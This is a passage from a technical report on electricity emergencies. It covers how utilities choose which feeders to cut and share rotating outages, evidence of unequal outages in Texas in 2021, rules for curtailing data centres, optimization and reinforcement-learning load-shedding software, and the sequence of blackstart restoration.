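Relay feeders offer more relief because a deep manual cut creates a surplus of them. Suppose the relays must cover 25 per cent of connected load, as in Texas. Before the emergency, that takes all 750 MW of relay feeders. After a 1,500 MW cut, only 1,500 MW remains connected, so the relays need to cover 375 MW and the other 375 MW is surplus. In this example the surplus is always a quarter of the cut. If operators rotate the relay feeders so that half are on at any time, each is dark for 12 hours a day, and the ordinary feeders are dark for about 16 hours instead of 22.

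Using the surplus works only if the control room can see how much load each relay feeder is carrying, and if the feeders still connected are spread across the frequency settings. It also halves the load the relays could drop in a sudden failure. In the first minutes of an emergency, with frequency falling and more plants likely to trip, a cautious operator would keep all 750 MW armed. By the second evening of a steady shortage, the case for using the surplus is much stronger.

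A planner can write that distinction into the plan under Part 1.2.5.4. For example, operators might use relay feeders for manual cuts only after the cut has lasted two hours, frequency has stayed near 60 hertz throughout, and live readings show more than 25 per cent of connected load on relays. The figures are debatable, but the company can discuss them with its RC months before an emergency, since the RC has to review the plan anyway.

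## Sharing rotating outages among customers

A utility can comply fully with EOP-011-4, *Emergency Operations*, and still cut power to the same neighbourhood every evening. None of the standard's eight requirements obliges a utility to rotate outages, and none mentions income, medical need or how long a customer may stay without power. The critical loads it protects are those the grid depends on.

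### Who decides what the standard leaves out

Retail customers fall under state authority. FERC applied that principle to load shedding in PJM's area in 2004, when it held that PJM decides where, when and how much load to cut, and the local distribution company decides how to carry out the cut. PJM (2026) relied on that order in a filing about data centres, and cited emergency rules in Pennsylvania and Virginia as examples of how states use their authority. Municipal utilities and cooperatives mostly answer to their own councils and boards.

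State rules tend to exempt some customers, rotate outages among the rest and keep a register of homes with medical need. California exempts hospitals, police and fire stations and similar services, and PG&E prints each customer's outage block on the bill. A large customer in California can get an exemption by promising to cut the load on its whole circuit by up to 15 per cent whenever the utility asks.

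The medical registers offer less protection than many people on them probably assume. California's Medical Baseline programme gives households that depend on electrical equipment cheaper power and extra warning, but does not exempt them from rotating outages. In Texas, registering as a "critical care" customer does not guarantee supply either. A practical reason is that exempting a home means exempting its whole feeder. If one home in a thousand relied on such equipment and the homes were spread at random, 78 per cent of feeders with 1,500 homes would include at least one, so exempting them all would leave few feeders to rotate.

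### Who lost power in Texas and California

Texas did not share the power cuts evenly in February 2021. ERCOT's load shedding lasted 70.5 hours and at its deepest took about a quarter of expected demand, so a perfectly even rotation would have left nobody without power for more than about 18 hours. *The Winter Storm of 2021*, a survey of 1,500 residents of ERCOT's area by the University of Houston's Hobby School of Public Affairs (2021), found that 69 per cent had lost power, for 42 hours on average, typically including one unbroken stretch of 31 hours. Those hours include outages from broken lines, and people misremember times. But memory errors cannot plausibly account for the 31 per cent who reported no outage, and an even rotation would have included them.

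The evidence is less clear on whether the burden followed race or income. *Frozen Out in Texas* (Carvallo, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) compared satellite images of night-time light before and during the storm and matched the darkened areas to census data. Areas with a high share of minority residents were more than four times as likely to lose power as predominantly white areas, and income did not account for the gap. *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm of 2021* (Lee, Maron and Mostafavi, 2022) used phone location data and other sources to study Harris County, which includes Houston, and found significantly wider and longer outages among both low-income and minority groups.

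Both methods have weaknesses. The satellite passes over once, in the small hours, and cloud and snow change how bright a town looks from above. A quiet phone may belong to someone who went to stay with relatives. Neither source shows whether a utility opened a feeder or ice brought it down, so a gap between areas might reflect old lines and overhanging trees as much as a load-shed list. Both also compare areas, not households. Utilities hold records that would settle most of these questions, including smart meter data on when each home lost supply and which breakers the utility opened.

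There is much less evidence for August 2020. California's official analysis counted customers by utility, not by income or race. Based on about 5.5 million electric accounts at PG&E and 5 million at SCE, roughly 5.5 per cent of PG&E's customers lost power on 14 August, compared with 2.6 per cent of SCE's. PG&E's outages averaged about eight minutes across all its customers, and SCE's less than two. These figures don't show which neighbourhoods either company chose.

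### Homes that share a feeder with a hospital

Outages can fall unevenly by income or race even if nobody considers either. Some homes, rich or poor, keep power because they share a feeder with a hospital. During the Texas storm, office towers in central Austin stayed lit while homes elsewhere in the city froze, and the city's utility explained that the downtown circuits also served critical customers. If hospitals, fire stations and water plants are concentrated in some districts, the homes that benefit will be too.

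A fourfold gap between districts in the chance of losing power probably has causes besides exempt feeders, such as storm damage or errors in the satellite measure. If a utility cuts every feeder it is allowed to cut, as many in Texas nearly did, a district's chance of losing power equals the share of its feeders that are not exempt. If 30 per cent of feeders in one district are exempt and 10 per cent in another, the second district is 1.3 times as likely to lose power. To produce a fourfold gap, the utility would have to exempt at least three-quarters of the feeders in the favoured district, even if it exempted none in the other. Utilities also held back feeders with automatic relays, which increases the share spared, but those feeders would have to be spread very unevenly across districts to produce such a gap.

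People can fairly complain about a racial gap in outages even if no one intended it. A planner who draws up the list without looking at who lives on each feeder has made no choice about race, but keeping the list after someone has mapped the result is a choice. The remedy depends on the cause. Moving a hospital onto its own feeder allows the homes around it to be included in the rotation, but it doesn't prevent outages caused by ice bringing down lines.

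### Five rules applied to three feeders

A planner who wants to be fair still has to decide what fairness requires. For example, an operator might have to cut at least 4 MW for the next hour, and disconnecting any one of three feeders would be enough.

| Feeder | Load | Homes | Homes registered with medical equipment | Hours dark this week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, small apartments | 4 MW | 2,500 | 0 | 5 |
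| B, large houses | 8 MW | 1,600 | 10 | 4 |
| C, large houses, many older residents | 6 MW | 1,200 | 60 | 2 |

Harm here means one point for each home that goes an hour without power, plus 50 if the home has medical equipment. A home's burden is the points it has built up over the week.

| Rule | What the operator compares | A | B | C | Feeder cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal hours | Hours dark so far; the lowest goes next | 5 | 4 | 2 | C |
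| Equal energy | Kilowatt-hours lost per home so far; the lowest goes next | 8 | 20 | 10 | A |
| Least harm | Points the next hour would add across the feeder; the lowest goes next | 2,500 | 2,100 | 4,200 | B |
| Protect the worst-off | Burden of the worst-off home on any feeder after the cut; the lowest result wins | 204 | 255 | 204 | A |
| Lottery | Nothing; each feeder has an equal chance | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Any |

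The simplest rule is to give each feeder equal outage hours, which ordinary rotation approximates. This rule cuts feeder C because it has had the fewest outage hours so far, even though it has by far the most people on medical equipment.

Equalizing the energy each customer loses works against people who use little, though it sounds just as neutral. An apartment on feeder A draws 1.6 kilowatts and a house on feeder C draws 5, so the apartment must go without power for about three hours to lose as much energy as the house loses in one. The rule would cut A for this hour and the next before its homes had lost as much as C's.

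The least-harm rule puts the outage on B because only ten homes there have medical equipment. The rule of protecting the worst-off excludes B because those ten homes have already been through four outages. It ties A with C, since the worst-off home is on B whichever of the two loses power, and then picks A because the next worst-off home fares better. The two rules differ on an old question in ethics, whether many small losses can outweigh a grave loss to a few.

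These answers could change for different reasons. If the extra weight for a medical home were above 90 points instead of 50, the least-harm rule would cut feeder A instead of B. No engineering study can determine that weight. The worst-off rule depends on the register being complete. A single unregistered oxygen user on feeder A would have the heaviest burden of anyone, and the rule would then cut C. Tenants who move often or have never heard of the register are the most likely to be missing from it.

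A lottery needs no data, and nobody can accuse the operator of favouritism. But with three feeders, there is a one in nine chance that three draws will all pick the same one, and a lottery doesn't account for medical needs known to the utility. It suits cases where feeders differ little or another rule produces a tie. A planner can also combine rules, for example by rotating for equal hours while limiting how long any feeder with registered medical homes stays off. EOP-011-4 would permit any of these.

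### Whether data centres should go before households

A 200 MW data centre uses as much power as 40 feeders of 5 MW, or about 40,000 homes by the rule of thumb that ERCOT's chief executive used in 2021. An operator can disconnect it with a few switching operations, and many data centres have backup generators that would carry the load. By the least-harm rule, it should usually be disconnected first, unless it runs something like an emergency call system. But a site that takes power straight from the transmission grid may not be in the rotation, because rotation lists consist of distribution feeders.

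Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers sites of 75 MW or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have arrangements, including equipment where necessary, that let the utility curtail them during firm load shed. The law also lets ERCOT call on large sites' backup generators in an emergency and provides for a market in which large users sell reductions in their demand in advance.

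PJM has a larger problem and less power to solve it. Its capacity auction for 2028/2029, held in July 2026, fell 6,831 MW short of the reliability requirement, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*. That figure is the shortfall in the planned margin, not the amount of load PJM expects to cut. On 13 August PJM asked FERC to approve an Interim Resource Adequacy Service for data centres and other large loads that connect after 1 June 2027. These customers could connect without bringing new generating capacity, but when reserves ran low PJM could call on them to reduce their demand to cover the missing capacity. The service would apply only in years when the whole region was short of capacity.

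| Rule | Which large users | When they reduce | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW or more, connected after 2025 | During firm load shed | Law since June 2025 |
| PJM's interim service | Connected after 1 June 2027 without enough new capacity | Before paid demand response | Rejected by FERC, 9 October 2026 |
| Model tariff from Virginia's regulator and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group | Large commercial and industrial customers that a state designates | After demand response, before broad manual cuts | Due by 1 February 2027 |

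PJM's *A Reliability Framework for Rapid Large Load Growth* places the new service at EEA 1, the start of the emergency sequence, and manual load shedding at EEA 3. PJM would therefore have interrupted new data centres before households, and also before customers it pays to be interruptible. The data centres would have faced more frequent interruptions in return for a quicker connection.

PJM's main argument, set out as its Board's view in *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026), was that new large loads that do not bring enough supply should not make service less reliable for everyone else. PJM added that such a customer could avoid the obligation by bringing capacity, and would be paid for reductions unless it waived payment. But the cut-off date fits this argument about cause badly. A data centre that opened in May 2027 would escape the obligation,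 while an identical one that opened in July would not. PJM's filing also quotes its independent market monitor as attributing the capacity shortfalls to existing data centres as well as new ones.

FERC accepted a registry of large users but rejected the service. T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’* reports that FERC found parts of the plan appeared to place obligations directly on retail customers, dictate which of them utilities would curtail, and set a retail rate through the payments. FERC also found that the plan appeared to discriminate against large loads. PJM had anticipated the first objection. Its dispatchers would have ordered a number of megawatts cut in each utility's zone, and utilities and states would have picked the customers. FERC's reading is still understandable, because PJM would have calculated that number from a list of particular customers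 and created the service to curtail them.

PJM's defence also shows a gap in the plan. If the order specified only megawatts, a utility in a state with no rule to cut data centres first could have met it by cutting power to households. PJM expected states to write those rules, and acknowledged that they might define a large load differently. Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports that PJM now cannot single out data centres, so it implies that FERC's decision removed more protection for homes than it did. PJM did lose the early trigger and the pressure it would have put on developers to bring their own supply.

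The decision does not bar separate treatment of large loads either. FERC had already accepted a service in SPP that lets new large loads connect early if they agree to curtailment until there is enough generation or transmission. FERC commissioner David Rosner also supported the aim of PJM's plan. According to Fox 32 Chicago, he said that data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but that state regulators should write the rule and operators should exhaust voluntary demand response first. This order of steps matches the Virginia model tariff, not PJM's proposal.

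Texas could act alone because ERCOT's separate grid is outside FERC's authority over wholesale rates, and one legislature governs both ERCOT and the utilities. PJM needs rules from every jurisdiction it covers. The November 2026 elections changed who will help write them, and Allsup (2026) notes in *What the midterms mean for data center developers in PJM* that the incoming leaders campaigned on affordable energy and limits on data centres. According to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), six grid operators have filed rules for large loads, and the rules differ on curtailment and on whether a project must bring its own supply.

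Four days after FERC's decision, a Department of Energy order took effect that let PJM call on backup generators to serve some of the same load, on the same terms SPP had in July. A data centre can keep its computers running on its own generators. The order expired on 16 October, and it did not settle which customers a utility should cut if the generators were not enough.

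## Software that decides which load to cut

Once a utility has a list of feeders it may open and a rule for sharing outages, much of the remaining work is calculation, which software can do in three quite different ways.

| Method | Time available | How it picks the cut | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relays with fixed settings | Under a second to a few seconds | Each relay opens its feeders when frequency or voltage passes a preset level | On grids across North America |
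| Optimized rotation schedule | Minutes to a day ahead | A solver searches for the best timetable of outages | Case studies and test feeders |
| Learned controller | A second or less | A neural network trained on simulated faults turns measurements into cuts | Simulation |

### Relays and the size of the cut

*AC Dynamics-aware Trajectory Optimization with Binary Enforcement for Adaptive UFLS Design* (2025) contrasts conventional underfrequency relays, which cut preset amounts of load, with adaptive schemes, which adjust the amount based on how fast frequency is falling, how far it has fallen, or both.

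The rate at which frequency falls gives the size of the shortfall by the formula given earlier, rearranged as ΔP = 2 × H × S × (df/dt) ÷ f₀. On the illustrative grid, with 50,000 MW of spinning machines and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, a fall of 0.9 hertz per second means 6,000 MW is missing. An adaptive scheme could cut that amount at once instead of waiting for frequency to pass one threshold after another. But if the true inertia constant that day is 3 seconds, the same loss makes frequency fall at 1.2 hertz per second, and the scheme, still set to 4 seconds, cuts 8,000 MW.

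A scheme that relied on the rate of frequency decline alone would also have done little for Texas in February 2021, when frequency fell so slowly that the formula would have given a shortfall of no more than about 10 MW.

When relays cut load, the System Operator does not control the size or timing. Under EOP-011-4, the company still decides how far relay circuits may overlap with critical loads and with the manual list, and the operator judges when conditions warrant cutting relay circuits by hand.

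### A rotation timetable as a mathematical program

A rotation timetable answers a yes-or-no question for each feeder in each period. Let x(f,t) be 1 if feeder f is off in period t and 0 if it is on. Let L(f,t) be the feeder's expected load, and D(t) the megawatts that the Transmission Operator must cut. With one-hour periods, the program that cuts the least energy is:

minimize Σ L(f,t) × x(f,t), summed over all feeders and periods

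subject to these rules:

- **Required cut:** Σ L(f,t) × x(f,t) ≥ D(t), summed over all feeders, in every period.
- **Consecutive hours:** x(f,t) + x(f,t+1) + … + x(f,t+K) ≤ K, so no feeder stays off for more than K hours in a row.
- **Protected feeders:** x(f,t) = 0 in every period for each feeder on the critical list.
- **Fairness:** among the other feeders, the most hours off minus the fewest hours off is at most G.

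The planner can also replace the fairness rule with a penalty in the objective, equal to λ times the gap in hours. The weight λ is the number of megawatt-hours of extra outage the planner would accept to narrow the gap by one hour.

Suppose a small utility must cut 5 MW in each of three hours. Feeder A carries 6 MW, B carries 5 MW and C carries 4 MW. Feeder H also carries 5 MW, but it serves a hospital and is protected. No feeder may be off for two hours in a row (K = 1), and the gap may not exceed one hour (G = 1).

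| Rules applied | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Energy cut | Hours off for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required cut and protected feeder | B | B | B | 15 MWh | 0, 3, 0 |
| Also the limit on consecutive hours | B | A | B | 16 MWh | 1, 2, 0 |
| Also the fairness rule | B | A | B and C | 20 MWh | 1, 2, 1 |

In the last row, cutting each feeder once would total 15 MWh, but C would be alone in one hour and fall 1 MW short. Some feeder must therefore go off twice, and the fairness rule then requires every feeder to go off at least once. Repeating C would bring the total to 19 MWh but still leave C alone in one hour. Repeating B avoids the shortfall, with a total of 20 MWh. C could equally well join the cut in hour 1 or hour 2, and the program ranks all three timetables equally.

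The fairer timetable cuts 4 MWh more load here, so in the version with a penalty the solver picks it only if λ is above 4. Most of the extra load is cut because a feeder is either on or off. If the utility could disconnect a third of the homes on each feeder every hour, cutting 15 MWh would satisfy every rule. *Data-Driven Outage Management Scheme for Enabling Resilience During Extreme Events* (2025) moves in that direction by using smart-meter data to choose groups of customers to serve in turn.

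The same paper covers cold load pickup, which can make a timetable that looks sound fail. If each returning feeder draws twice its usual load for an hour, the example has no solution. Cutting B in hour 1 raises the requirement in hour 2 to 10 MW, which means cutting both A and C. When they return, the requirement rises to 15 MW, and only B is available. A solver can report that no timetable meets the rules, but a person has to choose which rule to break. Here it has to be the limit on consecutive hours, because even opening the hospital's feeder would not shed enough load.

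The utility in the earlier arithmetic, with 330 rotating feeders, would have 15,840 yes-or-no variables for a day of half-hour turns. Solvers handle such problems by first allowing fractional answers, which gives a lower bound on the cost. They then split the problem into branches by fixing variables at 0 or 1, and discard any branch whose lower bound is higher than the cost of the best timetable found so far. If time runs out, the operator gets that timetable and a limit on how much its cost could exceed the lowest possible.

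### What the schedulers save, and what they count as fair

*Optimal Rotational Load Shedding via Bilinear Integer Programming* (2018) compared an optimized timetable with a simple round robin of one-hour outages, using the Pakistani utility Lesco as its example. The round robin cost 465,640 units and the optimized timetable 360,210. The paper reports a 29 per cent reduction, which is the saving divided by the optimized cost. Measured against the round robin, the usual baseline, the reduction is about 23 per cent. The round robin spread outages equally, so a planner who cares most about equal hours may have little reason to abandon it.

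Other work makes the trade-off explicit. *Fairly Extreme* (2023) minimizes outages in a damaged grid and tests fairness both as a term in the objective and as a single added constraint. It finds that the constraint gives the user a flexible way to study how much each degree of fairness adds to outages. For wildfire shutoffs, *Sharing the Load* (2022) uses a weight β between 0 and 1, where values near 1 favour the smallest total cut and values near 0 favour fairness. Its program also counts earlier cuts, so a neighbourhood that lost power on Monday has higher priority for keeping it on Tuesday.

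*Consumer safety-oriented scheduling of rotating power outages during heat waves* bases outage schedules on estimated harm rather than equal hours. It uses building simulations and smart-meter data to estimate how hot homes on each feeder would become without power, and ranks feeders by that risk every hour. Equal hours ignore differences between homes, such as an old house without shade that may become dangerous sooner than a new one. The ranking also builds in a judgment that indoor heat is the harm that matters, so it doesn't account for the risk to a household that depends on an oxygen machine.

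In *Orchestrating Distributed Assets to Expand Resilience During Rolling Outages*, Poudel, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) schedule customers' own energy resources together with the outages, so that homes without generation also share the available power. This gives the program more supply to allocate, but the planner still has to define a balanced allocation.

Such a program is well suited to the duty in EOP-011-4 to "minimize" the overlap of manual-cut circuits with critical loads and with relay circuits. A solver could find the smallest overlap that still leaves enough load to cut, which would give an auditor a benchmark that the standard lacks. It cannot supply the list of critical loads or choose K, G or λ, which together define what the company means by fairness.

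### How a learned controller chooses a cut

Some emergencies develop too quickly for load to be cut on a schedule. After a short circuit, air-conditioner motors may stall and draw so much current that local voltage stays low for many seconds and may then collapse. Undervoltage relays respond to low voltage, but each acts only on readings at its own substation, without coordinating with the others.

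*Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (2025) shows how a fixed response can fail. It simulates two different hostile disturbances on a grid of 14 buses (the points where lines, loads and generators connect) and cuts the same load each time. One disturbance ended, but the other grew worse.

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software by trial and error. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Load Shedding for Emergency Voltage Control*, applied it to a standard 300-bus test grid, with these parts:

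- **State:** what the controller observes, namely the voltage at 154 buses and the share of load still connected at 46 of them.
- **Action:** at each step, cut between 0 and 20 per cent of the original load at each of those 46 buses.
- **Reward:** a score that falls when voltage is below a recovery curve, when the controller cuts load, and when it orders a pointless cut. If any voltage is still below 95 per cent of normal four seconds after the fault clears, the score drops by 10,000.

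The controller is a neural network, and training means finding weights that earn a high total score. The training software makes small random changes to the weights, runs each altered network through simulated faults, and moves the weights towards the changes that scored best. With 128 random changes, each tried in both directions on nine faults, one round takes 2,304 simulations. Training takes less than ten hours on more than a thousand processor cores. Once trained, the network needs only a quick calculation to turn measurements into load cuts.

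The score contains value judgments that look like technical choices. Its weights set how much voltage recovery justifies losing a megawatt of load. Every megawatt counts the same at every bus, so the score gives a water plant no priority and doesn't account for which neighbourhood lost power last time.

### The HADREC tests

The 2020 paper came out of HADREC, a project at the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). The project's partners included Google and the utility PacifiCorp. PNNL (2019) had reported from earlier tests that the approach could reduce the number of affected customers by 20 to 65 per cent. Later tests used much larger grids.

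| Simulated grid | Test cases | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 120 faults | Undervoltage relays | Better score in every case that needed a cut |
| 300 buses | 170 faults | Undervoltage relays | Better score in 98.8% of cases |
| 300 buses | 170 faults | Model-predictive control | Similar scores, in 0.72 seconds instead of 63.31 |
| Synthetic Texas grid, about 2,000 buses | 56,000 scenarios | Undervoltage relays | 26% less load cut on average |
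| Model built on PacifiCorp data | One published case | Generator protection | 300 MW of generation tripped instead of 1,000 MW |

Model-predictive control simulates the grid's future behavior and solves an optimization problem at each step. The last row concerns disconnecting generators, so it does not measure load saved.

The 98.8 per cent is a share of cases won on score, and the scoring put the relays at a disadvantage. Their last stage acts when voltage stays below 90 per cent of normal, but the score includes a penalty for anything under 95 per cent after four seconds. A bus that settled at 93 per cent would trip no relay and still incur a penalty of 10,000 points. The relays trailed by more than 10,000 points in more than half the cases, and Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the relays failed to restore voltage. Some of those failures may reflect the relay settings as much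 as the lack of learning. The 26 per cent from the Texas test is a better measure of load saved. *Convergence of AI, Physics, Computing, and Control for Intelligent Power System Control* (Huang, 2023) presents it as an average over all the scenarios.

The tests went beyond the training cases. On the 300-bus grid, the controller was trained on faults at nine buses and tested on faults at 34, some longer than any in training. The Texas test doubled the number of fault locations and operating conditions, and included longer faults. But all the faults were single short circuits on a grid whose model the software already had. *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a follow-up on the 300-bus grid, also gave the controller each fault's location, start time and duration, which a real control system would first have to detect.

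Huang describes a version that adapts to changed conditions in 5.3 minutes, which is fast enough for a forecast updated every hour. In Texas, five generators failed in the five minutes before 1:49 a.m., so the grid could have changed again before the adaptation finished.

PNNL's *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023), the project's final report, adds a hybrid method that switches between the learned controller and fixed rules depending on grid conditions. PNNL tested it on a real-world system of 20,000 buses, about the scale of the western grid. PNNL states that the project met its targets but does not report how much load the method saved on that system.

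### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent papers focus on how controllers behave in cases they were not trained on, often using smaller grids or other kinds of control. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (2025) describes a controller trained to limit cascades that unfold in several stages and tested on grids of 14 and 118 buses.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes a system in which a learned controller proposes an action and a fixed program simulates the result, then blocks the action if it is unsafe. The system kept a simulated grid running longer than the methods it was compared with, and it also worked on a larger grid without retraining. Because the fixed program does not depend on what the controller learned, it offers protection in cases that training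 missed, provided its simulation is accurate.

*Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (2026) left three of its eight faults out of training. Its controllers steadied the grid after those three in about 7 to 12 seconds, while a central controller averaged 43 seconds over all the faults. The paper's controllers appear to act by charging and discharging storage, so the result is better evidence for learned control in general than for learned load shedding.

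### From simulation to the control room

In *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) found that most machine-learning methods proposed for power systems had never reached real use. The causes they list include scarce data on rare events, grids whose layout keeps changing, and operators' distrust. Their examples of real use are mainly equipment monitoring and forecasts of wind and solar output. One entry, for Florida, mentions critical load prioritization but gives no details. They list HADREC as ongoing research. Its final report, from March 2023, describes a link to commercial control-room software, but no use on a live grid and no follow-on funding. Malik still describes deployment of learned grid control as limited.

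PNNL (2021) presents HADREC as decision support for operators, and Huang and colleagues write that it is fast enough to let operators verify an action when necessary. That is hard to reconcile with the voltage problem HADREC was built for, because the recovery curve in the tests requires voltage to return to 90 per cent of normal within half a second, which is too little time for anyone to review a cut. In this use, the software would replace relays, and people would have to approve its behaviour beforehand.

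In a slower emergency, operators have time to consider software's advice, but the learned controller's speed matters less. Near New Orleans in May 2025, MISO took 21 minutes to issue its first order. A model-based calculation that takes a minute would have been fast enough, if it can run at that speed on a much larger grid.

In such an emergency, software of either kind could decide how much load to cut at each substation, and when, so that relief arrives in an "adequate" time. R1 of EOP-011-4 leaves that choice to the Transmission Operator and its System Operators. The software would not choose which feeders to open to achieve, say, a 20 per cent cut at a bus. *Fairly Wired* (2025) notes that methods which allocate cuts by bus are often unfair between households. The utility would still have to exclude feeders with critical loads and decide how to share the cut among the rest. The utility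 would also have to decide how many substations to put under the controller, because the plan should, as far as possible, keep any circuit the software may open automatically off the manual list.

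## Writing a restoration plan and choosing the sequence

When load shedding fails to stop a collapse, part of the grid loses power and the Transmission Operator (TOP) has to restore it under the plan that EOP-005-3 requires, sometimes starting from a single generating unit. In the first hours, the operator reconnects customers mainly because the generators need load, so a street of houses may get power before a hospital whose feeder is too large.

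PJM (2026) describes the usual order of work in its restoration manual. Operators find out what has failed, start the blackstart units, carry their power to other plants, restore critical load, join the resulting islands, connect to neighbouring areas and return to normal operation. PJM calls its procedures a general guide, because nobody can predict where a grid will break apart.

### From a dark grid to a first island

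Operators begin with poor information. Alarms flood the control room, and according to PJM's training course *System Restoration* (2020), the software that normally estimates conditions across the grid does not work in a blackout. PJM also warns that breaker positions on a screen do not show whether a line is fit for service, so operators need field crews to check.

Delay makes restoration harder because substations depend on stored energy and steam units cool down. PJM requires batteries at substations on the bulk power system to last at least eight hours, but some gas-insulated breakers can stop working after one to six hours without heating. A small combustion turbine can start in about ten minutes and a large one within an hour, but a steam unit may need one to 20 hours, depending largely on how hot it still is. PJM therefore gives hot units that can return within four hours priority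 for start-up power.

The first power comes from a Blackstart Resource, often a hydroelectric unit or a combustion turbine with its own starting engine. A unit also qualifies if its design lets it keep running after the grid has lost power. The operator uses the Blackstart Resource to energize a cranking path, the lines and transformers that lead to the next plant, which needs power for its pumps and fans before it can generate any.

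Voltage limits the choice of path. A long, lightly loaded line produces reactive power (measured in megavars), which raises the line's voltage, and a small generator can absorb only a limited amount. By PJM's figures, a 40-mile overhead line at 230 kilovolts produces about 12 megavars, while five miles of underground cable at the same voltage produces 25 to 75, so the shortest route may be unusable. To limit the rise, operators can set the generator's voltage low before energizing a line, disconnect capacitor banks, switch in reactors (coils that absorb reactive power) and connect load along the way.

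Once the next unit is running and synchronized with the first, the island can carry more load and start other plants. The operator repeats the process until the island can join others.

Nuclear plants get early attention because they need off-site power to stay safely shut down. PJM aims to supply it within four hours, including to units that were already off before the blackout. A nuclear unit needs at least a day, and often two, to return to service, so for the first day the operator must serve it as a load. The four-hour target also limits which blackstart units are suitable, since one that takes three hours to start leaves only an hour to build the path to the plant.

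### Blocks of load and cold load pickup

Connecting a 5 MW feeder barely changes the frequency of a normal grid. On an island with 100 MW of spinning machines and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the frequency would initially fall at 0.375 hertz per second, according to the formula given earlier. That is 500 times faster than on the illustrative 50,000 MW grid. Operators therefore add load in small blocks and let the generators settle after each one.

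A common rule of thumb limits a block of load to 5 per cent of the generating capacity synchronized to the island. PJM's *System Restoration* (2025), a guide for trainee operators, applies it to an island with 1,500 MW synchronized, where the limit is 75 MW. The trainee must decide whether to connect all 75 MW while frequency is 59.9 hertz. The guide gives the generators a 5 per cent droop, so their governors raise them from no load to full load as frequency falls by 5 per cent, or 3 hertz. A block of 5 per cent of capacity therefore lowers frequency by about 0.15 hertz, in this case to 59.75. That is the bottom of the range PJM tries to hold during restoration, so the operator should first raise frequency to just above 60, as PJM's manual advises.

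The relevant size of a block is the load the feeder draws when the breaker closes, which after a long outage includes cold load pickup. Suppose each home on a feeder has a 4-kilowatt electric heater that normally runs 40 per cent of the time, and uses 0.8 kilowatts for everything else. The home draws 2.4 kilowatts on average. After the outage the heater runs continuously and the home draws 4.8 kilowatts, so cold load pickup doubles the feeder's load. Motors starting together add a surge for the first few seconds.

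How much load rises after an outage depends on how much the heaters normally run. If the weather is so cold that they run 90 per cent of the time, the same home goes from 4.4 to 4.8 kilowatts, an increase of only 9 per cent. If they normally run 20 per cent of the time, its load triples, provided the house has cooled enough for them to come on. Once an outage is long enough that every heater comes on when power returns, a longer one does not raise the peak but makes it last longer.

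With a multiple of two, the rule gives these limits:

| Synchronized capacity | Largest block | Largest feeder, by its normal load |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 5 MW | 2.5 MW |
| 300 MW, after a 200 MW unit joins | 15 MW | 7.5 MW |
| 1,500 MW | 75 MW | 37.5 MW |

At 100 MW, a typical 5 MW feeder is twice as large as it should be, so the operator has to find a smaller one or send a crew to split it.

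PJM's manual also limits load pickup by type of machine, to 5 per cent of rating for steam units, 15 per cent for hydro and 25 per cent for combustion turbines. A 100 MW combustion turbine could therefore pick up 25 MW, five times what the general rule allows, but that figure is a limit on what the turbine can survive. With a 5 per cent droop, frequency would fall about 0.75 hertz. Starting from 60, it would settle at 59.25, below the 59.5 at which PJM has operators call on reserve or cut load. An operator who knows the machine might still go somewhat above 5 MW, especially after raising frequency first.

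The choice of feeder depends on its relays as well as its size. PJM advises against reconnecting feeders with underfrequency relays early on, because ordinary load pickup in a small island can push frequency low enough to trip them again. For the earlier example of a utility with a 3,000 MW peak, following this advice excludes a quarter of the load from early restoration.

### Two operators with the same island

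Suppose the 100 MW unit is a combustion turbine that carries 20 MW of load and needs 40 MW to run steadily. The 200 MW unit is a steam plant, still hot, which needs 8 MW for its pumps and fans. If that power takes more than an hour to arrive, the plant will be too cool to restart until the next day.

One operator sends power to the steam plant immediately, in two steps of 4 MW. Another first connects four feeders, which takes 20 minutes at five minutes each. Each feeder normally carries 2.5 MW, but the four together draw 20 MW when cold, which brings the turbine to its steady level.

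The first operator runs the turbine below its steady level for longer, and if the turbine trips, the island goes dark and the work starts again. The second uses up a third of the hour, and the gain fades because the 20 MW falls towards 10 MW as the houses warm up and their heaters start cycling again.

PJM's manual supports the first operator by ranking cranking power above restoring customers, and the second by telling operators to load each unit past its minimum as soon as possible. When a neighbouring area asks for cranking power, PJM gives the request priority once the supplying island has stabilized, but these two operators would probably disagree about when that is.

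Once the steam unit joins, the limits rise to 15 MW and 7.5 MW. Suppose the unit needs another 50 MW to run steadily. Several 7 MW feeders near the plant serve only homes. A 4 MW feeder that serves a hospital is at the end of a cable that nobody has energized yet. All of these feeders are within the limit. The first operator connects four of the nearby feeders one at a time, which adds 56 MW of cold load and steadies the steam unit in about 20 minutes. The second energizes the cable and reconnects the hospital, because its backup generator may not last, and accepts that the steam unit will run unsteadily for longer.

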